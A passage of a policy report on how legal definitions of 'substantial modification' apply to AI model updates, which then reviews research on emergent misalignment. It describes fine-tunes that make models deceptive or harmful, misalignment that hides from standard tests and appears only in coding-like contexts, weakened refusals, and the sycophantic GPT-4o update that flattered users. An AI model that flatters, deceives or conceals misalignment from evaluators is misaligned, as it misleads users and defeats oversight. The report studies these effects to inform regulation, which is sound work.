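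The developer must run the test after a simple event, such as the end of a post-training phase, so it does not have to judge in advance which updates matter. It still has to judge whether the results show a "material" change, but by then it has recorded evidence that a regulator or auditor can ask to see.

METR does not claim that these points are right for every developer, and it leaves a blank for the developer to justify its choice. Outsiders would also have trouble verifying the compute trigger, for the same reason as with Anthropic's old rule. The triggers for post-training and new tools are easier to verify, because internal records would show when each phase ended or when a tool was deployed.

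### Three OpenAI releases

OpenAI has documented some releases in much more detail than others. It published its current framework in May 2026, after the three releases below, so the framework did not apply to them. Comparing the releases with the framework still shows where the company's practice differs from its written criterion.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI reported large gains in programming over GPT-4o, an earlier general model, but its explanation depended on how GPT-4.1 compared with the best models available, not on how much had changed. Part of this reasoning would still apply today, since OpenAI's six-month review covers only its most capable models. It would not be enough by itself under the state laws, because a model above their compute threshold remains a frontier model even after its developer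 releases a better one.

OpenAI documented GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card. OpenAI described the new model as more conversational, which was one of the main changes. The addendum included new tests of how the model responded to users who showed signs of a mental health crisis or of emotional dependence on it. These tests measure propensities, which are not among the examples in OpenAI's current rule for updating a report, so the company documented more than the rule clearly requires. An addendum makes it easier to see what is new, which the state laws do not require, but readers also need the original card to understand the whole model.

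OpenAI published a separate system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the model was markedly better at programming than earlier models, and that chief executive Sam Altman called it the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. A new report would be easy to justify under any of the three developers' criteria, because the model was more capable, it had reached a new risk category, and OpenAI could hardly have relied on an assessment that put its predecessors in a lower category.

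In these three cases, the amount of documentation matches the model's importance and risk category better than its version number. OpenAI wrote an addendum for 5.1 and a full card for 5.3, a difference no one could have predicted from the version numbers alone. Three releases by one company are too few to establish a general pattern, and OpenAI chose the format each time.

### Complaints and outside checks

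In an early public accusation under SB 53, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The dispute seems to have been about the safeguards that OpenAI had to apply to a model in the "high" category, not whether the model was a substantial modification of an earlier one.

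Outsiders can more easily make a complaint about safeguards than about an undocumented update. The developer has already announced the model, published its risk category and described what it will do for models in that category, so an outsider can compare these statements. To complain about an undocumented update, an outsider first has to discover that the model has changed, then show that the change was large and find a criterion precise enough for the developer to have broken it.

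*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments, and that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. For updates, whistleblowers are probably the most useful of these, since employees can see test results that never become public.

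Some companies have made it easier for staff to notice and report problems. Anthropic commits to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its voluntary policy. Meta has a complaint policy and is developing further procedures for confidentially reporting failures to follow its framework. Reports made through these channels go first to people inside the company, although Anthropic updates its board on them quarterly.

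In its industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic argues that third parties should ideally determine which developers must provide risk analyses and whether those analyses are adequate. It also says that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, so a developer would not need a new one for every release. An outside body would then have to decide when an updated model no longer fit the category, using a definition of substantial change that did not come from the developer.

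## Laws that do define a substantial modification

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not define "substantially modified", though their drafters could have borrowed a definition from other legislation. The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification of a high-risk system by its effect on the system's compliance or intended purpose. California's AB 2013, a law on training data, bases its definition on changes in functionality or performance, while Colorado's AI Act of 2024 based its definition on the risk of discrimination. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined the threshold by an amount of compute.

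A hypothetical hiring tool makes these laws easier to compare. A software company builds a tool that ranks job applicants and explains each ranking in writing, using an open model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company then fine-tunes the model on 20,000 past hiring decisions to make its judgments firmer. This takes about 10²⁰ operations, or one three-millionth of the original training. The new version also ranks people with career breaks lower, which mostly harms women. Nobody at the company intended this.

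### The EU definition for high-risk systems

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose falls in a listed area, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement, or if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before releasing such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. Providers of hiring tools do this assessment themselves.

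*Article 3*, a page of the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, defines a substantial modification in point 23. It is a change after release that is "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the change, they become the provider.

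The sentence is clumsily worded and could mean that a change of purpose counts even if the provider had planned it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, applies the "not foreseen" condition to both kinds of change. The two readings differ little in practice, because a purpose the provider had planned and assessed would already be part of the assessed purpose.

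The fine-tuned hiring tool probably meets this definition. Its new bias may affect compliance with the accuracy and data requirements, and the company had not foreseen that bias. The amount of compute is irrelevant. A change could count without any training, since *Recital 128* of the EU AI Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

The law is less clear about how large the effect on compliance must be. Under the recital, a change that "may affect" compliance is enough, while the article requires that compliance "is affected". The article prevails if they conflict, but the company cannot know whether a change affects compliance or only might until it has tested the new version. It is also unclear whether compliance is "affected" when a system becomes slightly less accurate but still meets the requirements. CERRE suggests basing guidance on significant effects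 on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. That limit is sensible, although the definition does not include the word "significant".

### Changes the provider determined in advance

Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a change to a system that continues to learn after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it in the initial conformity assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

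Suppose the hiring company's tool learned automatically from each new decision. The company could state this in its first assessment, and add that the gap between the shares of men and women the tool shortlists would stay below three percentage points. A change that kept the gap at two points would be exempt. If the gap grew to eight points, the change would fall outside what the company had assessed.

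Manual fine-tuning is harder to fit into this exemption, because recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting". The company can instead rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any foreseen or planned change. Either way, it has to plan for the change before the first release.

Under this rule, a provider can reduce how often it must repeat the assessment by planning updates in advance. CERRE calls the breadth of the initial assessment a strategic choice, because a provider that describes many possible updates does more work at the start and less later. However, a provider could describe updates so loosely, for example as "periodic retraining to improve performance", that almost any update appears planned. A numerical limit, such as three percentage points, prevents this.

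A planned change to one AI system can still affect others. In one of CERRE's hypothetical cases, a hospital uses several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates the risk of surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm after the operation. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, under a plan it had declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm system's vendor tested it on scores that had a different meaning, so it may now perform worse. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, so it is uncertain whether anyone has to reassess the combination.

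### The origin in product law

The EU took the idea from its rules on physical products, which the Commission explains in the Blue Guide. CERRE sets out the guide's three conditions for treating a modified product as new:

- The product's original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen.
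- Someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

All three conditions must hold. The AI Act is stricter in one respect, because a new purpose is enough even if the risk does not rise. The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. After a substantial modification, it does not require the manufacturer to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the change did not affect. If regulators take the same approach to AI, a new conformity assessment will often require much less work than the first.

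### Why the definition does not fit general-purpose models

The Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A hiring tool has such a purpose, but a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model to write poetry or plan chemical syntheses has not moved it outside its purpose, because that purpose was never limited.

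A regulator could in theory compare a modified model with the intended tasks listed in the provider's documentation, but the list is usually very broad, and no one has carried out a conformity assessment for those tasks. Half of the definition therefore has no baseline for comparison. The other half doesn't work either, because it refers to requirements that apply only to high-risk systems.

General-purpose systems, such as chatbots built on these models, have the same problem. CERRE observes that they generally lack an assessed starting point with which to compare a later version. The Act deals with them through a separate rule in Article 25, under which anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. A company that connects a licensed chatbot to a template for ranking CVs falls under this rule even if it doesn't change the model's weights.

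In other cases, it is hard to identify when anyone changed the system's purpose. For example, a company might give all its staff a general assistant, which some people in the personnel department then use to compare candidates. The change is even harder to identify when the system can use tools and plan its own work, because an agent might begin to sort applicants as one step in a larger task that nobody regarded as recruitment. CERRE considers the rule poorly suited to such agents because it assumes that a person decided how to use the system.

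### CERRE's proposals and the missing guidelines

CERRE wants the AI Office to publish criteria, worked examples and lists of changes that do and do not count. It would classify changes by where they occur:

- in the model, for instance through fine-tuning or distillation
- in the surrounding system, through new tools, data sources or system prompts
- in the safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds
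- in the organisation, such as who oversees the system

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification with almost the same structure, and CERRE uses the draft guidance on the Act as one of its templates. Under that draft, the test for a software update is whether it brings new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, for example by making a new kind of attack possible.

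CERRE also considers having providers check periodically whether a series of small updates, none substantial alone, has added up to a substantial modification. The hiring tool's provider would compare the current version with the one in the first assessment, even if each monthly fine-tune had changed the tool's rankings only slightly. The author, Daniel Schnurr, does not recommend the check outright, because it would add to providers' costs.

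His general advice is to keep routine updates outside the regime, so that companies do not avoid improving their systems. This suits companies that update their products often. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on providers being able to tell a routine update from a harmful one, and the hiring company thought its fine-tune was routine.

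The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice on an official EU portal, announced that the Commission would develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues that year. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, but they don't address which changes are substantial. The guidelines on modification had apparently not appeared by late November, when Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported a consultation on a different document, a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights.

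That template is also relevant to changed systems, because certain organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start and update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. This duty could apply even if the provider has not substantially modified the system, for instance if an employer begins using a hiring tool on a different group of people.

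The Commission still has some time. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the Act will cover a system already on the market by the date that applies to it only if its design is "significantly changed" afterward.

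This is another test, and it applies first. If the company releases its hiring tool in November 2027 and fine-tunes it in 2028, someone has to decide whether fine-tuning changes a system's design. If it does not, the company never has to carry out a first conformity assessment, so there is no assessment to compare a later change with.

### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, AB 2013 has required the developer of a generative AI system or service to publish a summary of the system's training data before making the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to the public in California. The law defines a substantial modification as a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine tuning".

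The hiring tool's fine-tune fits this definition well if the tool counts as available to the public. The fine-tune made the tool's verdicts firmer, as the company intended, and also changed who appears at the top of the list. The definition applies however little compute the company used and whether or not it foresaw the effect on women. The change doesn't have to come from training either, because "other update" is broad enough to include a new search tool that lets a chatbot answer questions about current events.

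The definition also determines who has the duty. AB 2013 counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use as a developer, so a company can become one by fine-tuning someone else's model once, using little compute. That is almost impossible under the EU's one-third test or California's frontier law.

The summary that the company must then publish is of little use for safety. It covers details such as the sources of the data, whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted works, and when the developer collected it. The hiring company would disclose that it had used 20,000 past hiring decisions. A reader might suspect that a model trained on them would repeat old prejudices, but the law doesn't require the company to test for this or report what it finds. When the update is a new tool or system prompt, the training data hasn't changed, so the new summary would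 be the same as the old one.

"Materially" is undefined, so AB 2013 replaces one vague word with another, though it does specify what has to change. It is less clear whether the definition covers a change in propensity. If a fine-tune left a chatbot's test scores the same but made it more willing to flatter its users, a regulator could call that a change in performance, and the developer could reply that the chatbot performs every task as well as before.

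AB 2013 defines "substantial" in terms of "material." If a court used that definition to interpret California's frontier law, which the same legislature passed a year later, it would weaken the argument that a "substantial" modification must be more than a "material" one. But AB 2013's definition applies only to its own provisions, and the legislature did not copy it into the frontier law. A low threshold is also less burdensome under AB 2013, where crossing it requires a revised data summary, than under the frontier law, where a large developer would have to summarize new assessments of catastrophic risk.

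xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The dispute is mainly about how much a data summary must reveal, so it may end without a ruling on which updates need a new one.

### Colorado's AI Act of 2024

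Colorado's act was about discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change to an AI system that results in "any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination". Within 90 days of such a change, developers would have had to update their public statements, and organisations using the system would have had to complete a new impact assessment.

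For the hiring tool, the answer depends on what the company could have foreseen. The fine-tune was deliberate, and the act did not require intent to discriminate. Past hiring decisions are a well-known source of bias, so the risk was probably foreseeable. The company could object that the risk was not new, because the earlier version might also have disadvantaged women somewhat. Settling that would require test results from both versions.

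A test based on one kind of risk is easier to apply than a general one because the company knows what to look for, but it does not cover other risks. The same fine-tune would not have been substantial under Colorado's definition if it had instead made the model better at writing malicious software or led it to invent qualifications for applicants of every background.

Colorado also copied the EU exemption for systems that continue to learn, with a small difference. The organisation using the system, rather than the provider as in the EU, had to determine the change in advance in its own impact assessment.

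The definition never took effect. Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law on automated decision-making that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the mandatory impact assessments that a substantial modification would have triggered. The 2024 definition is now mainly useful as a model for other legislatures.

### SB 1047's rule for derivatives

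SB 1047 would have covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the June 2024 version of the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have created a new covered model, and whoever fine-tuned it would have been its developer (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The final version also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million.

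Below that figure, a fine-tuned copy was a "derivative" of the original model. Unmodified copies and copies changed in any way other than fine-tuning, such as by adding tools or removing safeguards, were also derivatives. Changes other than fine-tuning could never make the modifier a developer, however dangerous the result.

The threshold was fixed at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For the smallest covered models, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, that was about 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third test. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, it was only 6%.

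The larger difference concerns models modified too lightly to meet the threshold. SB 1047 expressly left the original developer responsible for them, whereas the EU guidelines do not make clear who, if anyone, is responsible. Before releasing a model, the developer had to put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

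The original developer would therefore have remained responsible for the hiring company's fine-tune, and its effect on women would not have mattered, because discrimination was not a critical harm. A fine-tune of the same size that helped people design toxins would have mattered a great deal. It would not have required a new document, but the original developer would have had to consider such modifications in advance.

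This is a heavy burden for a developer that publishes its weights, and it drew some of the strongest criticism of the bill. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models and that the bill would discourage them from sharing their work. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, also opposed it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the requirements were not onerous and that developers only needed to be able to shut down copies they controlled. This addressed the fear that every downloaded model would need a remote off switch, but it did not address Li's point, because the duty to provide safeguards also applied to derivatives that the developer did not control.

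In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom objected to the use of size and cost. He warned that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. Under the June version, a new state body would have revised both compute thresholds every year from 2027. These revisions would have kept the thresholds in line with the size of new models, but would not have made compute a better measure of danger.

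### The same update under four tests

The table shows how the definitions apply to the hiring tool and three other hypothetical updates. The Colorado entries use the 2024 definition, and the SB 1047 entries show whether the modifier would have become responsible for the model.

| Update | EU Article 3(23) | AB 2013 | Colorado (2024) | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fine-tune with 10²⁰ operations makes a hiring tool biased against women | Yes, unless foreseen in the assessment | Probably | Yes, if the risk was new and foreseeable | No |
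| A fine-tune of the same size makes a general chatbot deceive its users | No, because the chatbot is not high-risk | Arguably | No | No |
| The provider of a hiring tool starts selling it for decisions on promotions as well, with the same weights | Probably, if the assessment covered only hiring | Probably not | Probably not, because the system itself is unchanged | No |
| Further training with 4 × 10²⁵ operations leaves a model's behaviour and test results much as they were | Probably not | Probably not | No | Yes |

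Each test covers a different set of updates. The compute test covers only the last update, which matters least to people who rely on the model. Only the purpose test is likely to cover the third, where the same tool affects different people and has different consequences for them. Colorado's risk test covers the biased hiring tool for the right reason, but it does not cover a deceptive chatbot. The performance test in AB 2013 comes closest to covering both low-compute fine-tunes, but the documentation that law requires would not mention either problem.

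The purpose test, like a compute threshold, rarely requires a company to evaluate its model first, since the company usually knows when it is offering a product for a new purpose. But neither test would show that the second update had made a chatbot deceptive.

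## Behaviour that changes after a small amount of fine-tuning

A fine-tune that uses almost no compute but makes a general chatbot deceptive would not meet most of the legal tests described so far. Since early 2025, researchers have produced models that behave much like this. They fine-tuned a model on a few thousand examples of one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing unsafe code, and it then gave harmful answers on different subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves in ways its developers and users do not want, however capable it is, so the fine-tuning mainly changes the model's propensities.

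### Insecure code and unrelated questions

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026; journal version of work first released in February 2025) describes fine-tuning a model on 6,000 programming tasks. The original experiment used GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models. In each task, a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant replied with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. It also sometimes praised Nazi ideology or recommended violence when users asked it harmless questions unrelated to programming.

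To measure this, the researchers repeatedly asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm and coherence. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after fine-tuning and never before it. For GPT-4.1, a later model, the rate was about 50%. These rates depend heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the original researchers picked the eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

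Betley and colleagues also trained three kinds of control model. One was trained on secure code, another was trained to comply with harmful requests, and the third was trained on the same insecure code, but in examples where the user asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. None of them showed similar misalignment. The third control is the most informative because it differed from the harmful fine-tune only in the apparent intent behind the code. A training summary that listed "code with security flaws" would describe both models.

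The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. A company that tested its fine-tuned model only for such refusals could therefore conclude that nothing had changed.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any of these fields, but not after training on correct ones. Answers with subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and subtle errors are harder to find in a data set. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also misaligned o3-mini, a reasoning model.

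### Small models and minimal adapters

A 2025 follow-up by Turner and colleagues, which Betley and colleagues summarise, extended the result to chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

Turner and colleagues also produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter is a small set of new numbers that a company trains while leaving the original weights fixed. Many of a model's weights are arranged in matrices, and a rank-1 adapter changes a matrix W by adding the product of two lists of numbers, b and a:

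W′ = W + s × b × aᵀ

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. If W is a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, it contains 25 million weights, but the adapter contains only 10,000. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behaviour with very few trained values as well as very little data.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect by training a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. A standard test of whether the model complied with harmful requests showed no strong sign of the change.

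### Replications and limits

The most useful replications measure how often the effect occurs. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They trained the open models on 5,400 examples for 43 steps. GPT-4o became misaligned, as it had in earlier work, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one run. The two models affected in both runs each had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more affected.

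Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 data sets and tested them for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. To make sure they were measuring a broad change, they removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers, and these hardly changed. They reported each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

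Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A Δ of 0 means no change, and a Δ of 1 means the worst possible rate. If a model was deceptive in 50% of tests before fine-tuning and 70% after it, Δ would be 0.4.

The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Newer models may be less susceptible to the effect, but two models are weak evidence, and the adapter could not modify an important part of Qwen's unusual architecture. Gemma also scored 0.425 for deception despite its low average. Ministral became less capable too, which may explain some of its apparent misalignment. Each result comes from a single training run.

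The insecure-code models in this study gave no misaligned answers on average to the original eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. A short standard test can therefore miss a change as well as exaggerate one.

Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona", a type of malicious character the model learned in pre-training. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also argues that fine-tuning draws on something the model already contains.

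*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the fine-tuning data, and rejects the idea that the whole model switches to an evil character. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average correlation between a question's distance from the fine-tuning data and the harmfulness of the response was −0.73. Rewriting the same content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the original model's internal activity could help predict the scores after fine-tuning.

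These explanations may be partly compatible, since a stored persona could appear more readily in some contexts than others. The prediction results matter more for regulation. If they prove reliable, a company could estimate the risk from its data before training, at little cost. But it would need access to the model's internal activity, which a customer fine-tuning through an API normally doesn't have.

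### Weaker refusals

When Qi and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Meta had released its Llama models openly and OpenAI had begun to offer fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data was enough to make models comply with requests the models had previously refused. Common, harmless data sets also weakened refusals, though less. This second finding is more relevant to documentation rules, because an ordinary company could cause the change without intending to.

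Later work supports this finding but also shows that the change is hard to measure. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety results varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up. Reported effects also vary greatly in size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by about 6.5%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) covers three models that process speech and other sound, and found that the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from single digits to as much as 87%. That figure is closer to a worst case because the researchers had selected the harmless recordings used for fine-tuning.

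*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several possible reasons for this fragility. Safety training may affect only a small part of the weights, and further training may pull a model back toward what it learned in its much larger pre-training. If so, a fine-tune that is small relative to pre-training can still disturb the safety training, because that was also small.

Defences have improved, but the evidence for them is limited. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes limits on how far fine-tuning can move a model's weights and internal activity, and tests them on four older models, from Llama 2 to Gemma 2. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a software library for measuring and repairing safety damage after fine-tuning. It is still uncertain whether these repairs survive further fine-tuning or work on a model whose training history is unknown. The library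 is meant for the company that did the fine-tuning, on the grounds that it is best placed to do this work. Under the EU's one-third test, however, that company will almost never have a provider's duty to check for safety damage.

In the experiments by Domingues and colleagues, average refusal rates fell by at most 6.3 percentage points and hardly changed in the two newest models. But most of their data sets trained the models to give wrong or harmful answers, so the result is only indirect evidence of how ordinary commercial fine-tuning affects newer models.

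### How much compute these changes used

The formula from earlier, C ≈ 6 × P × D, gives a rough estimate for two of these experiments. The first is the financial-advice fine-tune of Qwen2.5-14B by Rao and colleagues. They limited each example to 2,048 tokens, so one pass through 6,000 examples used at most 12.3 million tokens:

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (12.3 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The true figure is lower, because most examples were probably much shorter and the fixed weights needed no corrections of their own.

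The second is the insecure-code fine-tune of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so Schreiber and Goldstein use a third-party estimate of 200 billion parameters. The table uses assumed values of 1,000 tokens per example, which is high for short pieces of code, and 15 trillion pre-training tokens for each model.

| | Financial advice, Qwen2.5-14B | Insecure code, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
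| Fine-tuning tokens | 12.3 million at most | 6 million (assumed) |
| Fine-tuning compute | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| One third of the original compute (assumed) | 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning as a share of that third | about 1/400,000 | about 1/830,000 |
| EU substitute threshold | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, if the model has systemic risk |
| Fine-tuning as a share of the substitute | about 1/32,000 | about 1/460,000 |

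The assumptions could be badly wrong without affecting the conclusion. If Qwen's developer had used only a tenth as much pre-training data, the fine-tune's compute would still be about 1/40,000 of the one-third threshold.

Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem, because the harmful fine-tunes used about as much compute as their harmless controls. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing insecure code, and trained a control model on 6,000 answers containing secure code. Any threshold low enough to cover the insecure-code model would normally also cover the control and many ordinary commercial fine-tunes.

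### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can also change a widely used model's behaviour by accident, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, meaning inclined to please users rather than answer honestly. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users had seen it support delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

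OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, each involving new post-training. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward during reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up data probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI also saw the memory feature increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

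The update went through several kinds of review before release:

- Automated tests of capability and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI ran some tests for problems such as deception, but mainly used them to track progress.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
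- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not specifically identify sycophancy.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company therefore had to decide whether to trust the good test results or the testers' vague unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

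OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without new training. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its first explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

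OpenAI promised to block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It admitted that it had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

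OpenAI's later addendum for GPT-5.1 includes tests for emotional dependence, which is consistent with these promises, but one example does not show that the company has kept them for every update.

None of the EU or state duties discussed here applied in April 2025. OpenAI has not published how much compute the update used, but under the EU's lifecycle rule the amount would not matter today. Under the Code of Practice, a material change in a model's propensities is a ground for updating its Model Report, but at release OpenAI's own measurements gave it little reason to believe that such a change had occurred. A rule that depends on the developer's test results can fail if the developer tests for the wrong things. Users discovered the problem within three days, partly because flattery is easy to notice. A tendency that appeared only in rare situations could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

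### How many modifications does this evidence cover?

A defender of a high threshold could argue that most fine-tunes are harmless. The control experiments support this for emergent misalignment, since models trained on secure code or correct advice did not become broadly misaligned. The worst results also come mostly from artificial data. When Wang and colleagues used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In their experiments with mixed data, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Few companies would deliberately train a product on such data, but one could do so accidentally by collecting poor code or unreliable advice from the web.

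Another reply is that developers can prevent or reverse the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven affected training runs of open models they analysed, stopping early would have left a model that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. Betley and colleagues, however, had earlier found learning the task and becoming misaligned harder to separate in a 32-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured by their own tests.

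But the misalignment may only have become harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the researchers asked for answers in a format resembling the code examples, 22% were misaligned. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful examples could also pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers in a coding context. Even the control, training on code that users had requested for educational purposes, made GPT-4.1 misaligned in some contexts.

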